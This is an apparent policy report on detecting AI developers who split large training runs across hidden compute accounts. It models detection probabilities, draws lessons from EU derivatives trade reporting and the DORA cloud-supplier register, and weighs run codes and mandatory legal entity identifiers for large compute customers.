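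Some of Alder's links are harder to find than others. Suppose the probability of finding the link is 0.95 for the wholly owned subsidiary (b), 0.5 for the company whose board Alder appoints (c), 0.05 for the nominee's shell company (d) and 0.1 for the reseller (e). The chance of detection is then 55%, and it depends mostly on (c). If the scheme's rules ignore control without a majority of shares, the body will never link (c), and the chance falls to 14%. If the rules count the right to appoint a board, and somebody reliably reports it, the chance rises to 96%. Better software for comparing names could not make nearly as much difference.

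Alder could also keep its name off all five accounts. The body would then have to trace three of the five to a company that isn't in the pool. The chance of that is 50% at r = 0.5 and under 1% at r = 0.1.

Some countries may not join the scheme. If two of the four providers other than Alder's own are in such countries, only three of the accounts enter the pool and the body has to find both remaining links. The chance of finding both is r², which is 81% at r = 0.9 and 25% at r = 0.5. If a third provider is outside the scheme, detection is impossible.

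### Links hidden on purpose

The formula assumes that the links fail independently, as they might if the causes were misspelled names and late filings. But a developer that wants to avoid detection will try to hide all the links, so their failures would be correlated.

Suppose half of all developers with split runs make no effort to hide, and the body finds each of their links with probability 0.9. The other half do hide, and the body finds each of their links with probability 0.1. The body would then detect 99.6% of the open runs and 5.2% of the hidden ones, or 52.4% overall, whereas applying the formula to the average probability of 0.5 gives 68.8%. More than 99% of the runs it misses would belong to developers that were hiding. A pooling body that tested its software on a mixed sample could therefore report a respectable average and still miss most of the hidden runs, which are the ones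 it most wants to find.

The body can also find several links at once. If one lawyer set up all four of Alder's arrangements, a single leaked file might expose them all. In the extreme case, where the body finds either all four links or none, the chance of detection is r. At r = 0.9 this is lower than if each link were found independently (90% compared with 99.6%), but at r = 0.1 it is higher (10% compared with 5.2%). A careful developer would therefore use a different lawyer, agent and bank for each company, which costs more and means more people know about the scheme.

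A rule that companies obey can help even when other rules fail. If Alder's subsidiary truthfully reports its parent, the link to (b) is certain, and the body needs to find only one of the other three links. If each of those has a 0.1 probability of being found, the chance of detection is 27%, about five times what it was with all four links hidden. Alder could avoid using a subsidiary, but it would then have to find another account holder it trusts with $65 million of compute.

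### False merges

A lower cut-off finds more of Alder's links but also produces more false merges, and in a large pool even a tiny error rate produces many. Ten thousand customers form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). One false match per million pairs would create about 50 false links, which could affect up to 100 companies, or 1% of the pool.

Most of the 50 false links would not set off an alarm. Suppose 200 of the customers each use more than 5×10²⁵ FLOP. A linked pair can only exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in total if it includes at least one of these 200. If the false links were random, only about two of the 50 would do so. The rest would link smaller customers to each other, which does little harm until one of them grows.

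False links cluster where companies share a registered agent, a common name or a founder. Thirty customers at one agent's address form 435 pairs, and a program that treats the address as evidence of a match could join all thirty into one group with as few as 29 false links. If each customer used 4×10²⁴ FLOP, the group's total would be 1.2×10²⁶, and the body would search for a developer that doesn't exist. Large groups are also at risk of growing by mistake, as Han and colleagues found with language models, so the groups for the biggest genuine developers would tend to pick up other companies' records.

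A false merge could harm the companies involved. Two wrongly joined rivals, such as Birch and Cedar, could clear themselves only by disclosing how they use their compute. If the body showed its evidence to one of them, that might reveal the other's spending. A provider might also suspend service until the matter was resolved. A customer with 15,000 H100s at $2 an hour would lose about $5 million of computing a week, and a start-up that was raising money could lose much more. If a company's records were wrongly merged with those of a company on the US Entity List, its suppliers might stop selling to it.

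Heim and colleagues make a similar point about software that tries to identify what a customer's machines are doing. They think even a 5% error rate may be far too high in practice, because of the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. A body that pools reports should at least tell companies when it has linked their records, without revealing either company's figures to the other, and let them object before it acts.

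### Where to set the cut-off

A standard rule for decisions under uncertainty balances the two kinds of harm. The body should accept a match when its probability is greater than:

Harm of a false merge / (harm of a false merge + harm of a missed link)

If missing a true link does nine times as much harm as making a false one, the body should accept any match with a probability above 10%. The threshold rises to 90% if making a false link does nine times as much harm as missing a true one.

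The harm from a matching error depends on what the body does next. A question to a provider takes a few hours of somebody's time, so a 10% probability that the link is correct might well justify one. An order to stop a training run needs much better evidence. The body should therefore store each link's probability instead of a plain yes or no.

The following figures are invented, but they show what is at stake.

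| Cut-off | Probability of finding each link | False matches per million pairs | False links among 10,000 customers | Chance of detecting Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 34.8% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 68.8% |
| Loose | 0.7 | 20 | 1,000 | 91.6% |

A body that automatically reported every group above the threshold could hardly use the loose setting. A body whose staff checked the links first might be able to, since a small team could check a thousand links in a few months. The staff could also skip links that couldn't bring any total near the threshold.

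Another way to reduce the work is to start with the largest customers. If only 300 of the 10,000 use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they form 44,850 pairs. Even a loose setting, with one false match per thousand pairs, would produce only about 45 false links. All five of Alder's accounts would be in this smaller group. If Alder knew about the method, though, it could split its training run across more, smaller accounts.

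### Accounts below the reporting floor

The calculations so far assume that every account is in the pool. But a reporting floor of 5×10²⁵ FLOP would exclude all five of Alder's accounts, and no code or ownership record could link accounts that were never reported.

A lower floor makes hiding harder. To keep 2×10²⁶ FLOP below a floor of 10²⁵, Alder needs at least 21 accounts. If each account is at a separate site, splitting the run also wastes compute, so Alder has to buy more compute, through more accounts, to get the same model. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, it would then need about 42 accounts with a floor of 10²⁵ and about 720 with a floor of 10²⁴, or about 17 times as many. The extrapolation relies on a pattern measured at up to eight sites, so these figures could be far off, especially the second, but Alder would certainly find it hard to run hundreds of scattered clusters as one.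 Heim and colleagues doubted that a developer could find even ten providers with enough capacity without somebody noticing.

A low floor brings in more customers, which increases the number of false links. If a floor one-tenth as high brought in ten times as many customers, the pool would have about a hundred times as many pairs, and the 50 false links would become about 5,000 at the same error rate. Small customers also tend to have poorer records. The body could leave their reports unmatched until other evidence, such as a shared payment account, suggested that several belonged together.

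Detection also depends on how the floor is worded. Suppose it is 3×10²⁵ FLOP per quarter. Alder's accounts would exceed it if the run took 90 days, but with half as many chips for 180 days, each account would show only 2×10²⁵ FLOP per quarter and the providers would report nothing. A floor based on the running total over a year would catch both versions. Providers should also apply the floor to the combined use of customers they know to be related. Otherwise, Alder and its subsidiary could each stay just below it at the same provider.

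### The same compute counted twice

Double reporting by a provider and a reseller inflates the customer's total. If both report the 4×10²⁵ FLOP in account (e) and name Alder as the end user, and the body links all the accounts, Alder's total rises to 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP, although the run used 2×10²⁶. A second reseller in the chain would add another 4×10²⁵.

This changes little for Alder, which is over the threshold anyway, but it could wrongly put a smaller developer over the threshold. If that developer had only accounts like (a) and (e), its real total would be 8×10²⁵, below the threshold, but the pool would show 1.2×10²⁶. Company codes can't prevent this error and make it more likely, because both reports would carry the developer's correct code and the software would join them as a certain match.

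Using a reference to the original account, or an identifier for the run itself, is a safer way to remove duplicate reports than deleting those that show the same amount for the same period. Alder's five accounts each have 4×10²⁵ FLOP over the same 90 days, so that rule could treat four genuine accounts as copies of the first and reduce the total to 4×10²⁵. It could also miss real duplicates, because a reseller may report a different amount for the same compute if it assumes a different utilisation or sells part of its capacity to someone else.

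### Payments, chips, power and network traffic

Other evidence could make up for some of these faults, but no single kind would cover them all.

| Evidence | Link that company records don't show | Account below the floor | Compute counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Can reveal a common source of money | Helps if investigators already have a suspect | Can show that one company is reselling to another |
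| Chip locations and serial numbers | Little help | Can show chips that no report accounts for | Identifies the same machines in both reports |
| Power use | Perhaps, if sites pause together | Can show an unreported cluster | Can show that two reports exceed what one site could do |
| Network traffic | Can show sites working together | Helps if small providers keep records | Little help |

Payments are the most promising evidence for accounts (d) and (e), where Alder has no recorded ownership. At $2 per chip-hour, the five accounts cost about $325 million. If Alder's own account cost $65 million but its books show payments five times as large to computing and consulting firms, investigators would have reason to trace the difference. But payment is weak evidence of who directs a run, and a developer can pay a reseller in shares or services instead of cash. Banks would also need a legal reason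 to share the records.

The location of chips is weak evidence of who is using them, but a register of serial numbers would help to check whether the reports are complete. If a data centre holds 15,000 advanced chips and its provider reports customers for only 5,000, the other 10,000 may be idle or serving customers below the floor. If providers recorded which chips served which account, serial numbers would also resolve the double count in account (e), because two reports of the same chips in the same hours describe the same compute.

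Power use offers a rough check on the amounts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so each of Alder's sites would draw around 20 megawatts. A provider that drew this much for three months but reported no large customer would need to explain the discrepancy. The exact amount of computing is harder to infer because power use doesn't rise in proportion to computing. Heim and colleagues cite studies in which software distinguished kinds of computing work with about 95% accuracy, and others that did about as well from power draw alone. In these studies, the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real customers would be more varied.

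In principle, power records could also help link the sites. During the training of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, the machines alternated between about 38 minutes of work and 7 minutes of exchanging updates. If power use at five sites dipped at the same moments for three months, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. But newer versions of DiLoCo send updates while the chips keep working, which would remove most of the pause.

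Network traffic is the most direct evidence that two accounts serve the same run, and it doesn't depend on company registration data. Providers already meter traffic in and out of their clusters, partly for billing. A large run at one site would normally exchange little data with the outside, so regular bursts between clusters would stand out. No single provider could tell that the cluster at the other end belonged to a customer of interest, so Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult unless providers share information. They add that a developer could disguise the pattern by lengthening the gaps between exchanges.

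The sites in a split training run don't need to contact each other directly. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploaded its updates to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. A compute provider would have seen only a customer using a popular storage company, as thousands of others do. The storage company could more easily have noticed the connection, but a scheme that covered only compute providers would exclude it because it doesn't rent out AI chips.

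Imperfect traffic records could still help a great deal because they fail for different reasons than ownership records do. Suppose Alder has hidden its companies so well that ownership records have only a 10% chance of revealing each link, while traffic records independently have a 50% chance. The chance that at least one reveals a given link is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55%. Using both raises the chance of detecting the run from 5.2% to 76%. The gain would be smaller if Alder disguised the traffic at all its sites, because failures to detect the links would again be correlated.

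## What derivatives and bank-outsourcing reports show about shared identifiers

Authorities can use ownership files and traffic logs to reconstruct a connection between two companies after the fact, or they can make companies identify the connection themselves by putting the same code on every report about the same contract. Firms that trade derivatives in Europe have had to do this since 2014. Since 2025, EU banks and insurers have also had to file coded lists of their cloud suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors. In both systems, authorities have to join records from thousands of firms, as a body that pools compute reports would have to do.

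### Lehman Brothers and the LEI in trade reports

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to repay its debts. Before 2008, many firms traded derivatives "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and not on an exchange, and often only the two firms had a record of the contract. When Lehman Brothers failed, each of its trading partners knew its own contracts with Lehman, but no regulator had a list of them all. Even with such a list, the contracts would have been hard to add up because there was no common code for identifying Lehman's subsidiaries.

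Credit default swaps on Lehman's debt, which paid out if Lehman defaulted, caused similar confusion. Press estimates put these swaps at around $400 billion, but the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which kept a central record of many of them, had about $72 billion on file. After firms offset what they owed each other, only about $5.2 billion changed hands. A dealer that sold protection to one firm and bought the same protection from another added to the gross total twice while taking on little risk, much as a reseller can add the same compute to a pool twice.

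In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, companies that store the reports for regulators. The EU did this through the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which also covers derivatives traded on exchanges. Both sides of a trade must report it by the end of the next working day, and each report identifies the two companies by their LEIs. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the EU's repositories. According to its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), they held about 35 million records of open contracts in 2025 and received some 53 million new or updated reports a day.

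Since January 2018, a separate set of EU trading rules has barred investment firms from carrying out a reportable trade for a client that is eligible for an LEI but does not have one. The industry calls this "no LEI, no trade". Because so many clients were unprepared, ESMA let firms trade during the first six months for clients that had supplied the documents needed to apply for an LEI.

### One code for both sides of a trade

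Two LEIs identify the firms but not the contract, and two large banks may have thousands of open contracts with each other. The firms therefore also attach a unique transaction identifier (UTI) to their reports. Under the current international standard, a UTI consists of the LEI of the organisation that created it, followed by up to 32 characters that the organisation chooses. As long as each organisation never reuses a code, no two trades can have the same UTI.

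The two firms need to agree on who creates the code, or each will create its own. EU rules set an order of priority. If a clearing house stands between the two sides, it creates the code. Otherwise the trading venue may create it, and failing that, whichever firm the two have agreed on. If they have no agreement, they write both LEIs backwards, and the firm whose reversed LEI comes first in alphanumeric order creates the code. The LEIs are reversed because their first characters identify the issuer, so an ordinary sort would give the work to the clients of particular issuers. That firm must send the code to the other by 10:00 UTC the next working day.

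The repositories then check the reports in two stages. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) explains that the first stage, pairing, looks for two reports with the same trade code and the same two companies in opposite roles. The second stage, matching, compares the other details of the paired reports. According to A-Team Insight, there were 47 critical fields in 2019, with some tolerance for small differences in fields such as the time of the trade.

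### How many reports pair up

Two reports of the same trade need to agree on only three fields to be paired, but most reports failed at first. In June 2014, the head of DTCC's repository business said that reports were being paired for only 30% of over-the-counter trades, according to WatersTechnology's *DTCC, TriOptima Take Aim at European Repository Matching Rates*. The rate for exchange-traded derivatives was 3%.

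| Date | Reports covered | Share paired |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Over-the-counter trades split between repositories | 30% |
| June 2014 | Exchange-traded derivatives split between repositories | 3% |
| Early 2020 | Open derivatives that should pair | About 40% |
| End of 2020 | The same | 53% |
| Mid-2024 | Open derivatives | About 70% |
| End of 2025 | Open derivatives | 88–90% |
| End of 2025 | Securities loans and similar transactions | About 72% |

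The series is not fully consistent. The 2014 figures cover only trades whose two sides were reported to different repositories. Risk.net's *Just 3% of some futures reports can be matched* makes this clear for the over-the-counter trades. A-Team Insight gives an average pairing rate of 86% for February 2019, which is hard to reconcile with ESMA's 40% a year later unless the two used very different methods. ESMA's later figures are a better guide to progress than any comparison with the first year.

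The repositories themselves caused some of the early failures. Another Risk.net article, *DTCC and Regis-TR blamed for low futures matching rates*, reports complaints that two of the largest repositories made tens of millions of reports useless by withholding many of their futures reports from a shared matching scheme. Regulators intervened, and both repositories had to change their approach. National agencies in a compute scheme might be just as reluctant to hand over records, and their objections would be harder to overrule.

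By 2020, most of the failures seem to have come from mismatched codes. ESMA counted about 20 million unpaired open derivatives at the end of that year. In 3.2 to 3.7 million cases, the named counterparty had reported no contracts with the filing firm. Another 2.5 to 3 million came from firms that reported different numbers of contracts with each other. The counts cover slightly different groups of contracts, but these two problems together account for only about a third of the failures. In most of the rest, both firms had presumably reported the trade but used different codes for it.

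ESMA lists other causes of mismatches that could also arise in a compute pool. One firm may report every trade while the other reports a single combined position. In ESMA's example, one side reports 1,000 contracts and the other reports one. Countries also disagree about what counts as a derivative, so a contract may be reportable for one side only.

In 2024 the EU revised its reporting rules and required every firm to use the same electronic template. ESMA credits this with much of the latest improvement. But some of the gain since 2024 may be recovery from the disruption of the changeover. ESMA counted only about five million unpaired derivatives for 2021, while the 30% of reports that were unpaired in mid-2024 would be more than ten million at the 2025 volume. At the end of 2025, roughly four million reports were still unpaired.

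Direct contact with firms also helped. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to approach 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems. Fines can't have contributed much, since EU authorities imposed only €90,000 for breaches of the EMIR reporting duty in 2024. A body pooling national compute reports would have far fewer firms to contact.

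Pairing also doesn't guarantee that two reports agree. For securities loans and repos (short-term borrowing against bonds or shares), about 65% of records still failed the check on collateral at the end of 2025. The two firms may update the collateral at different times, so even honest reports can differ. Compute reports would have a similar problem with amounts, so it would be better to join them by code and allow some difference in FLOP than to require equal amounts.

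Supervisors found the data useful even when many reports didn't pair. Some national authorities checked derivatives reports almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, and used them in 2023 to look for exposure to troubled American regional banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) also relies on the reports, although ESMA's latest review still describes their quality as a significant impediment to the ECB's work on financial stability.

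### Combining data across countries

An unpaired report shows that there is a mistake but not who made it. If the two firms are in different countries, ESMA may have to involve both national authorities. If one firm is outside the European Economic Area, there is no second report to pair with the first, because only the European firm has to report under EMIR.

After Brexit, British firms' reports dropped out of the EU's derivatives data within weeks. Those firms had 28.5 million open contracts on file on 18 December 2020, about half of the EU total, and none by 29 January 2021. European firms still had to report their trades with British ones, so the British names stayed in the data, but nobody in the EU system could check those reports against the other side. If a country left a compute pool, its providers' reports would go too, and there might be no second report to show what was missing.

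The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies, compared three ways to combine trade reports worldwide. It counted 25 trade repositories, running or announced, in 11 jurisdictions.

| Model | Where the data would be | Who would combine it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically centralised | Copied into one global database | The central body |
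| Logically centralised | Left in the local repositories, with a central index | The central body, through searches of the local data |
| Raw data | Collected separately by each authority | Each authority for itself |

*Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (Lovegrove, 2014) found either kind of central system "highly preferable" to leaving each authority to aggregate the data itself. The logically centralised model is especially relevant to compute because governments might accept searches of their providers' reports more readily than they would send copies abroad. An index could still work out a developer's total, provided all local files used the same codes.

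Regulation Tomorrow, the legal blog that published Lovegrove's summary, reports the FSB's advice that work on a global system shouldn't wait for global identifiers. But the FSB says governments should deal with the legal obstacles, decide who would run the system, and work out the costs in more detail before launching a project.

The identifiers came first. International standard-setters published guidance on the transaction code in 2017, followed by a common product code and a list of standard data fields. The committee that oversees the LEI also took over these standards in 2020, and the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others have since written much of them into their rules. Nobody appears to have built the global aggregation system. A 2015 FSB review found that many member countries had legal barriers to sharing the data with foreign authorities, and agreeing on a code doesn't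 remove those barriers.

Inside the EU, where one law covers every member, authorities do share the data, but each sees only what its job requires. The European energy regulators' agency, for example, can see only derivatives on energy and emission allowances. A pool of compute reports could limit access in the same way. A country's officials could, for example, see only developers that exceeded the aggregation threshold and had used machines on its territory.

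### The EU register of cloud suppliers

Derivatives reports describe a contract between two firms, while a second European system, the register of information under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), describes a chain of firms. Since 17 January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their information technology contracts, including those for cloud computing. Regulators want to identify suppliers whose breakdown could disrupt the financial system because so many firms depend on them.

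The chain matters because a bank may rely on a cloud company without being its customer. Suppose ten banks buy software from ten different companies, all of which run it on the same cloud. None of the banks has a contract with the cloud provider, but a failure there would affect all ten. The register handles this by ranking each supplier. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, a lower number means the supplier is closer to the financial firm. One bank's entry might look like this.

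| Contract reference | Rank | Supplier | Company it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-118 | 1 | Software company | The bank |
| 2025-118 | 2 | Cloud company | The software company |
| 2025-118 | 3 | Data-centre owner | The cloud company |

The real DORA register identifies each company by a code. A supplier in the EU can use either an LEI or a European Unique Identifier. Projective Group's *The DORA Register of Information* says that a company outside the EU must have an LEI, while the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* says that it can use another valid code.

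A bank must list all its direct suppliers, but it has to list subcontractors only if they are material to a service that supports a critical or important function. If it buys a service from a company in its own group, though, it must always list the first subcontractor outside the group, however minor the service. A similar rule for compute would have fit Megaspeed's case, since its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries sold cloud services to each other. The report on a transfer within the group would also have had to name Apex, the first customer outside the group.

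The EU's three financial supervisory authorities held a voluntary trial in 2024 in which about 1,000 firms submitted their registers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, and missing entries were a common fault. The checks could detect invalid codes and empty required fields, but not subcontractors left out because the bank didn't know about them.

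The first compulsory filings, in early 2025, had many problems that had little to do with the suppliers. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade group for banks, describes them in *DORA Register of Information* (2025). National authorities wanted different file formats and interpreted the same validation rules differently. Some stopped checking a file at the first error and rejected it, so a bank could end up finding its errors one at a time. Even a capital letter in the wrong place could cause an error. AFME represents the firms that had to file, but Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2025), also saw the errors and issued a 24-page guide to the common ones, with a section on company codes.

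Codes also caused delays that the banks couldn't control, because the register requires an LEI for many suppliers but the suppliers have no general duty to get one. A small software company in Canada may see no reason to apply for an LEI just because a customer in Frankfurt must report one. AFME asked authorities to treat a missing LEI as a fault to correct over time, not as grounds for rejecting the whole register.

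Despite all this, the authorities were able to use the data within months. They designated 19 suppliers as critical and published the list on 18 November 2025, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list includes European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Identifying these three was an easy test of the data, since most people in the industry could have named them without a register. If fifty banks forget to list Amazon, hundreds of others will still include it, but a developer with a split run may appear in only five reports, and losing three of them would hide the run. The authorities don't appear to have published a pass rate for the compulsory filings to compare with the trial's 6.5%.

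### A contract code and a run code for compute

A compute scheme could borrow both ideas. A contract code would show how compute passes from a provider through resellers to the final user, and a run code would show which contracts serve the same training run.

The contract code is the easier of the two. A provider would create one for each large account. A reseller would create new codes for its own customers and state which of the provider's contracts the compute came from. For example, the reseller with account (e) might buy 6×10²⁵ FLOP, sell 4×10²⁵ to Alder and report only one other sale.

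| Contract | Drawn from | Rank | Seller | Buyer | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | None | 1 | Provider | Reseller | 6×10²⁵ |
| R1 | P1 | 2 | Reseller | Alder | 4×10²⁵ |
| R2 | P1 | 2 | Reseller | Another customer | 1.5×10²⁵ |

The second column prevents double counting. The pooling body subtracts R1 and R2 from P1 and finds that the reseller has 0.5×10²⁵ FLOP left, which it may have used, left idle or sold without reporting the sale. If the resales exceeded P1, either the companies would have measured the compute differently or the reseller would have bought some of it elsewhere. The body can ask about either discrepancy without first knowing who owns whom.

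In February 2026, the European regulator ESMA began publishing certain trading statistics from the transaction reports that firms already file, instead of from a separate set of reports. It removes duplicates centrally so that each trade is counted once, using a method that the authorities agreed on in advance. A compute scheme would also need a single shared method, or two countries could each subtract the same duplicate.

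Alder would ask the pooling body for a run code before it began training, and give the code to every company that supplied its compute. All five reports would then carry the same code, so their total of 2×10²⁶ FLOP would be visible without any record of Alder's subsidiaries. The code would also link a contractor's work to its client, and show whether a joint venture was training its own model or a partner's. It would distinguish between a developer's runs, which a total per customer can't do.

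A transaction identifier begins with a company's LEI, but a run code probably shouldn't, because every reseller that handled the code could look up the LEI and find out what the developer was buying elsewhere. The pooling body could instead issue random codes and keep the list of holders confidential.

Governments would have to define a run carefully, or they would repeat the trouble with trades and positions. A developer may restart training after a fault, try several versions, and refine the finished model in another country. One provider could count all this as a single run, while another might count twenty. A workable rule would require a developer to keep the same code as long as it continues from the same weights. Without a rule like this, Alder could save the model halfway through, apply for a second code, and report two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, neither of which exceeds the threshold.

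The pairing rates give a rough idea of how honest mistakes might affect such a scheme. Suppose the body relies only on run codes, and each of Alder's other four accounts carries the right code as often as trade reports paired. The body still has to link at least two of those four accounts to Alder's own.

| Reliability of the codes | Chance of detecting Alder |
|---|---|
| 30%, as for over-the-counter trades in 2014 | 35% |
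| 53%, as at the end of 2020 | 73% |
| 89%, as at the end of 2025 | 99.5% |

By this measure, a scheme that began as badly as European trade reporting did would miss most split runs in its first year, even if no developer tried to hide. It could probably improve faster, though, because a pool of a few thousand contracts is small enough for staff to telephone every provider whose report lacks a code, which would be impossible for 20 million derivatives.

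### Different reasons to report accurately

The comparison is much weaker for developers that want to hide. Both sides of a trade usually want an accurate record because each may have to prove what the other owes, so they compare records regardless of what the regulator requires. If one side fails to report, the gap is visible because the other side's report has no match.

In a compute contract, the provider and the customer both care about the number of chip-hours because the bill depends on it. But the provider loses nothing if the run code is wrong. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold benefits from a wrong code, and only the developer knows the right one. It could get a separate code for each account and describe the work as five smaller projects.

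Requiring reports from both sides wouldn't solve this. The shell company behind account (d) has a real contract with its provider, so both could report the same contract code, dates and 4×10²⁵ FLOP, and their reports would pair perfectly. Pairing confirms that the contract exists and that the two sides describe it in the same way. Alder isn't a party to the contract, so neither side has to mention Alder in its report. Derivatives reports have the same limitation, because a trader who deals through three front companies will have three sets of correctly paired trades.

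The bank register also depends on the filer's interests. A bank has good reason to list its suppliers, because it wants to know who could interrupt its service. A compute provider that asked its customers whom they serve might lose a sale to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Banks already find it hard to get an identifier code from suppliers with nothing to hide, so compute providers can expect more resistance from their customers.

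A run code would still make concealment riskier. At present, a developer that splits a run can say nothing, since nobody asks which run an account serves. With the code, it would have to make false statements about several accounts, and its engineers and contractors might know they were false. Other evidence could also contradict the statements. If two customers reported different run codes while their machines exchanged updates every half hour for three months, the pooling body could ask both to explain the exchanges.

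## Whether large compute customers should have to hold an identifier

Instead of looking for a developer's links after the fact, governments could require every large customer to declare them before it rents any chips. In its strictest form, the rule would forbid a provider to supply a customer with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in any twelve months unless the customer:

1. holds a current LEI, meaning one renewed in the past year;
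2. has given complete information about its parent companies;
3. has declared the end user of the compute;
4. has agreed to report any change in these details within, say, 30 days.

This amount of compute is only an example. It costs about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour, and all five of Alder's accounts exceed it. A provider would add together the usage of customers it knows are related. It would also treat its own AI teams as customers. Heim and colleagues warn that a company could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal.

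### Where the idea comes from

Nobody appears to have proposed this exact rule for AI, but existing proposals contain most of its parts. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have cloud companies deny unverified users compute above a threshold. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) recommends that Congress impose know-your-customer duties on cloud providers. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes reusable, tiered identity checks for people, companies and machines, and cites the LEI standard.

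EU investment firms already make supply depend on an LEI, under the principle of "no LEI, no trade". When American regulators asked whether investment advisers should have to identify their customers by LEI, GLEIF (2024), which receives a fee for every code, was in favour. GLEIF's recent work on AI addresses a different issue. Its *Solutions Featuring the LEI* describes a September 2026 paper on linking payment-making AI agents to the companies they act for.

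The case for the rule rests on five premises:

1. Large compute customers are few enough to check.
2. A code is cheap beside the cost of the compute.
3. Compulsion closes the gaps in coverage.
4. Governments can punish a customer for lying about links it had to declare.
5. Better links make a split run easier to detect.

### How many customers there would be

Heim and colleagues expect rules on frontier AI to affect a small set of customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a US bill called the FRONTIER Act, estimates that about five companies would fall into the bill's top tier.

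The identifier rule would have to cover many more customers, since a developer can split its run across accounts far smaller than those companies' budgets. But the supply of chips limits the number. At 34% utilisation, a million H100s can perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for at most about 1,000 customers using 10²⁵ FLOP each. The actual number per million chips would be much lower, because the biggest customers use hundreds of times more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A few dozen staff could check a list of this length.

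It would grow, though. If the price of compute halved every two years, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $4 million in four years, and many ordinary companies would buy that much. Governments would have to raise the threshold now and then. They should also be able to lower it, in case developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. In the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

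The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose members include cloud providers, made a related objection to the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal. It said that almost any purchase of compute "could result" in the training of a large model, so providers would have to question nearly every customer. This is a good objection to the 2024 wording, but a threshold set at a fixed amount of compute avoids it. SIIA itself says that a provider can normally see how much capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but nothing else about the customer's model.

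### What it would cost

LEI fees have changed little. The prices in the table come from LEI.direct's *Price list Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2025), LEI Worldwide's *LEI Registration & Renewal*, the Polish issuer KDPW's *Transparent conditions and no hidden fees* and *LEI Pricing for U.S. Companies*. Some of these prices exclude value-added tax.

| Seller | One year | Per year on a five-year plan |
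|---|---|---|
| LEI Worldwide | €49 | €37 |
| LEI.direct, in Germany | €59 | €49 |
| LEI.direct, in most other countries | €89 | €55 |
| KDPW | PLN 261 (about €60) | PLN 211 (about €50) |
| *LEI Pricing for U.S. Companies* | $75 | $50 |

About $11 of each year's fee goes to GLEIF, according to *New registration and renewal costs*. A $75 code would add about one dollar to every $870,000 that the shell company behind account (d) spends on compute.

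Most of the expense would be staff time. SIIA estimated that the 2024 proposal could cost American cloud providers $2.5 billion a year. It assumed that they would spend 5.2% of their $48.6 billion revenue on know-your-customer checks, as US banks had. The comparison is poor because banks check and monitor millions of small accounts. If a provider and a customer above 10²⁵ FLOP together spent $100,000 on lawyers and analysts, that would be a lot of work for one customer, but only 0.6% of a $16 million bill.

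SIIA's objection that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts is stronger. Governments could reduce the disruption by applying the rule to each contract when it is renewed, but a developer with a five-year contract would then be exempt for years.

Small firms and universities would find the requirement harder to meet. A start-up that can pay $16 million for chips can afford an LEI, but it may have no legal department to trace its investors. A university would have to say which of its research groups is the end user. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A similar exemption would be risky, because a company could pay a university laboratory to train its model and call the work research. It would be better to keep universities in the scheme, let a public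 body pay their fees, and accept a one-page declaration from them.

### Whether compulsion closes the gaps

The low lapse rate in India suggests that companies renew their codes when something they need depends on doing so. A rule that cut off compute when a code lapsed would give them a stronger reason to renew than most. Renewal is also quick, and LEI Worldwide promises to publish a new code within 24 hours. Providers should still allow a grace period, because stopping a training run on 15,000 H100s over a missed renewal payment would waste $720,000 worth of computing a day.

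Parent information would not improve just because it became compulsory, since a developer with something to hide could still give one of the permitted reasons for naming no parent. Governments would need a stricter definition of complete information:

- A company whose parent has no LEI gives the parent's name, country and registration number.
- A company that people control names them to the authorities in confidence.
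- A company that others control without consolidating it says who can appoint most of its board.
- Nobody may answer that the information is non-public.

The last change would exclude some honest companies whose home law forbids disclosure. Such a company could ask its government to confirm its parent company privately, but a government outside the agreement might refuse. The company would then have to provide certified documents or rent compute elsewhere.

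Renting compute in countries without the requirement is the more serious gap. SIIA predicted that the 2024 proposal would send both criminals and legitimate customers to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues, who favour oversight, agree that its success depends on many countries adopting it. Ramzanali reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the market for cloud infrastructure and related services, so agreement among a few governments would cover most of the supply. Requiring identifiers closes the gap in participating countries but may widen it elsewhere, because a developer that wants to hide will look for chips in the remaining third of the market. Each account it moves out of reach makes its total use harder to calculate.

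### Penalties for false declarations

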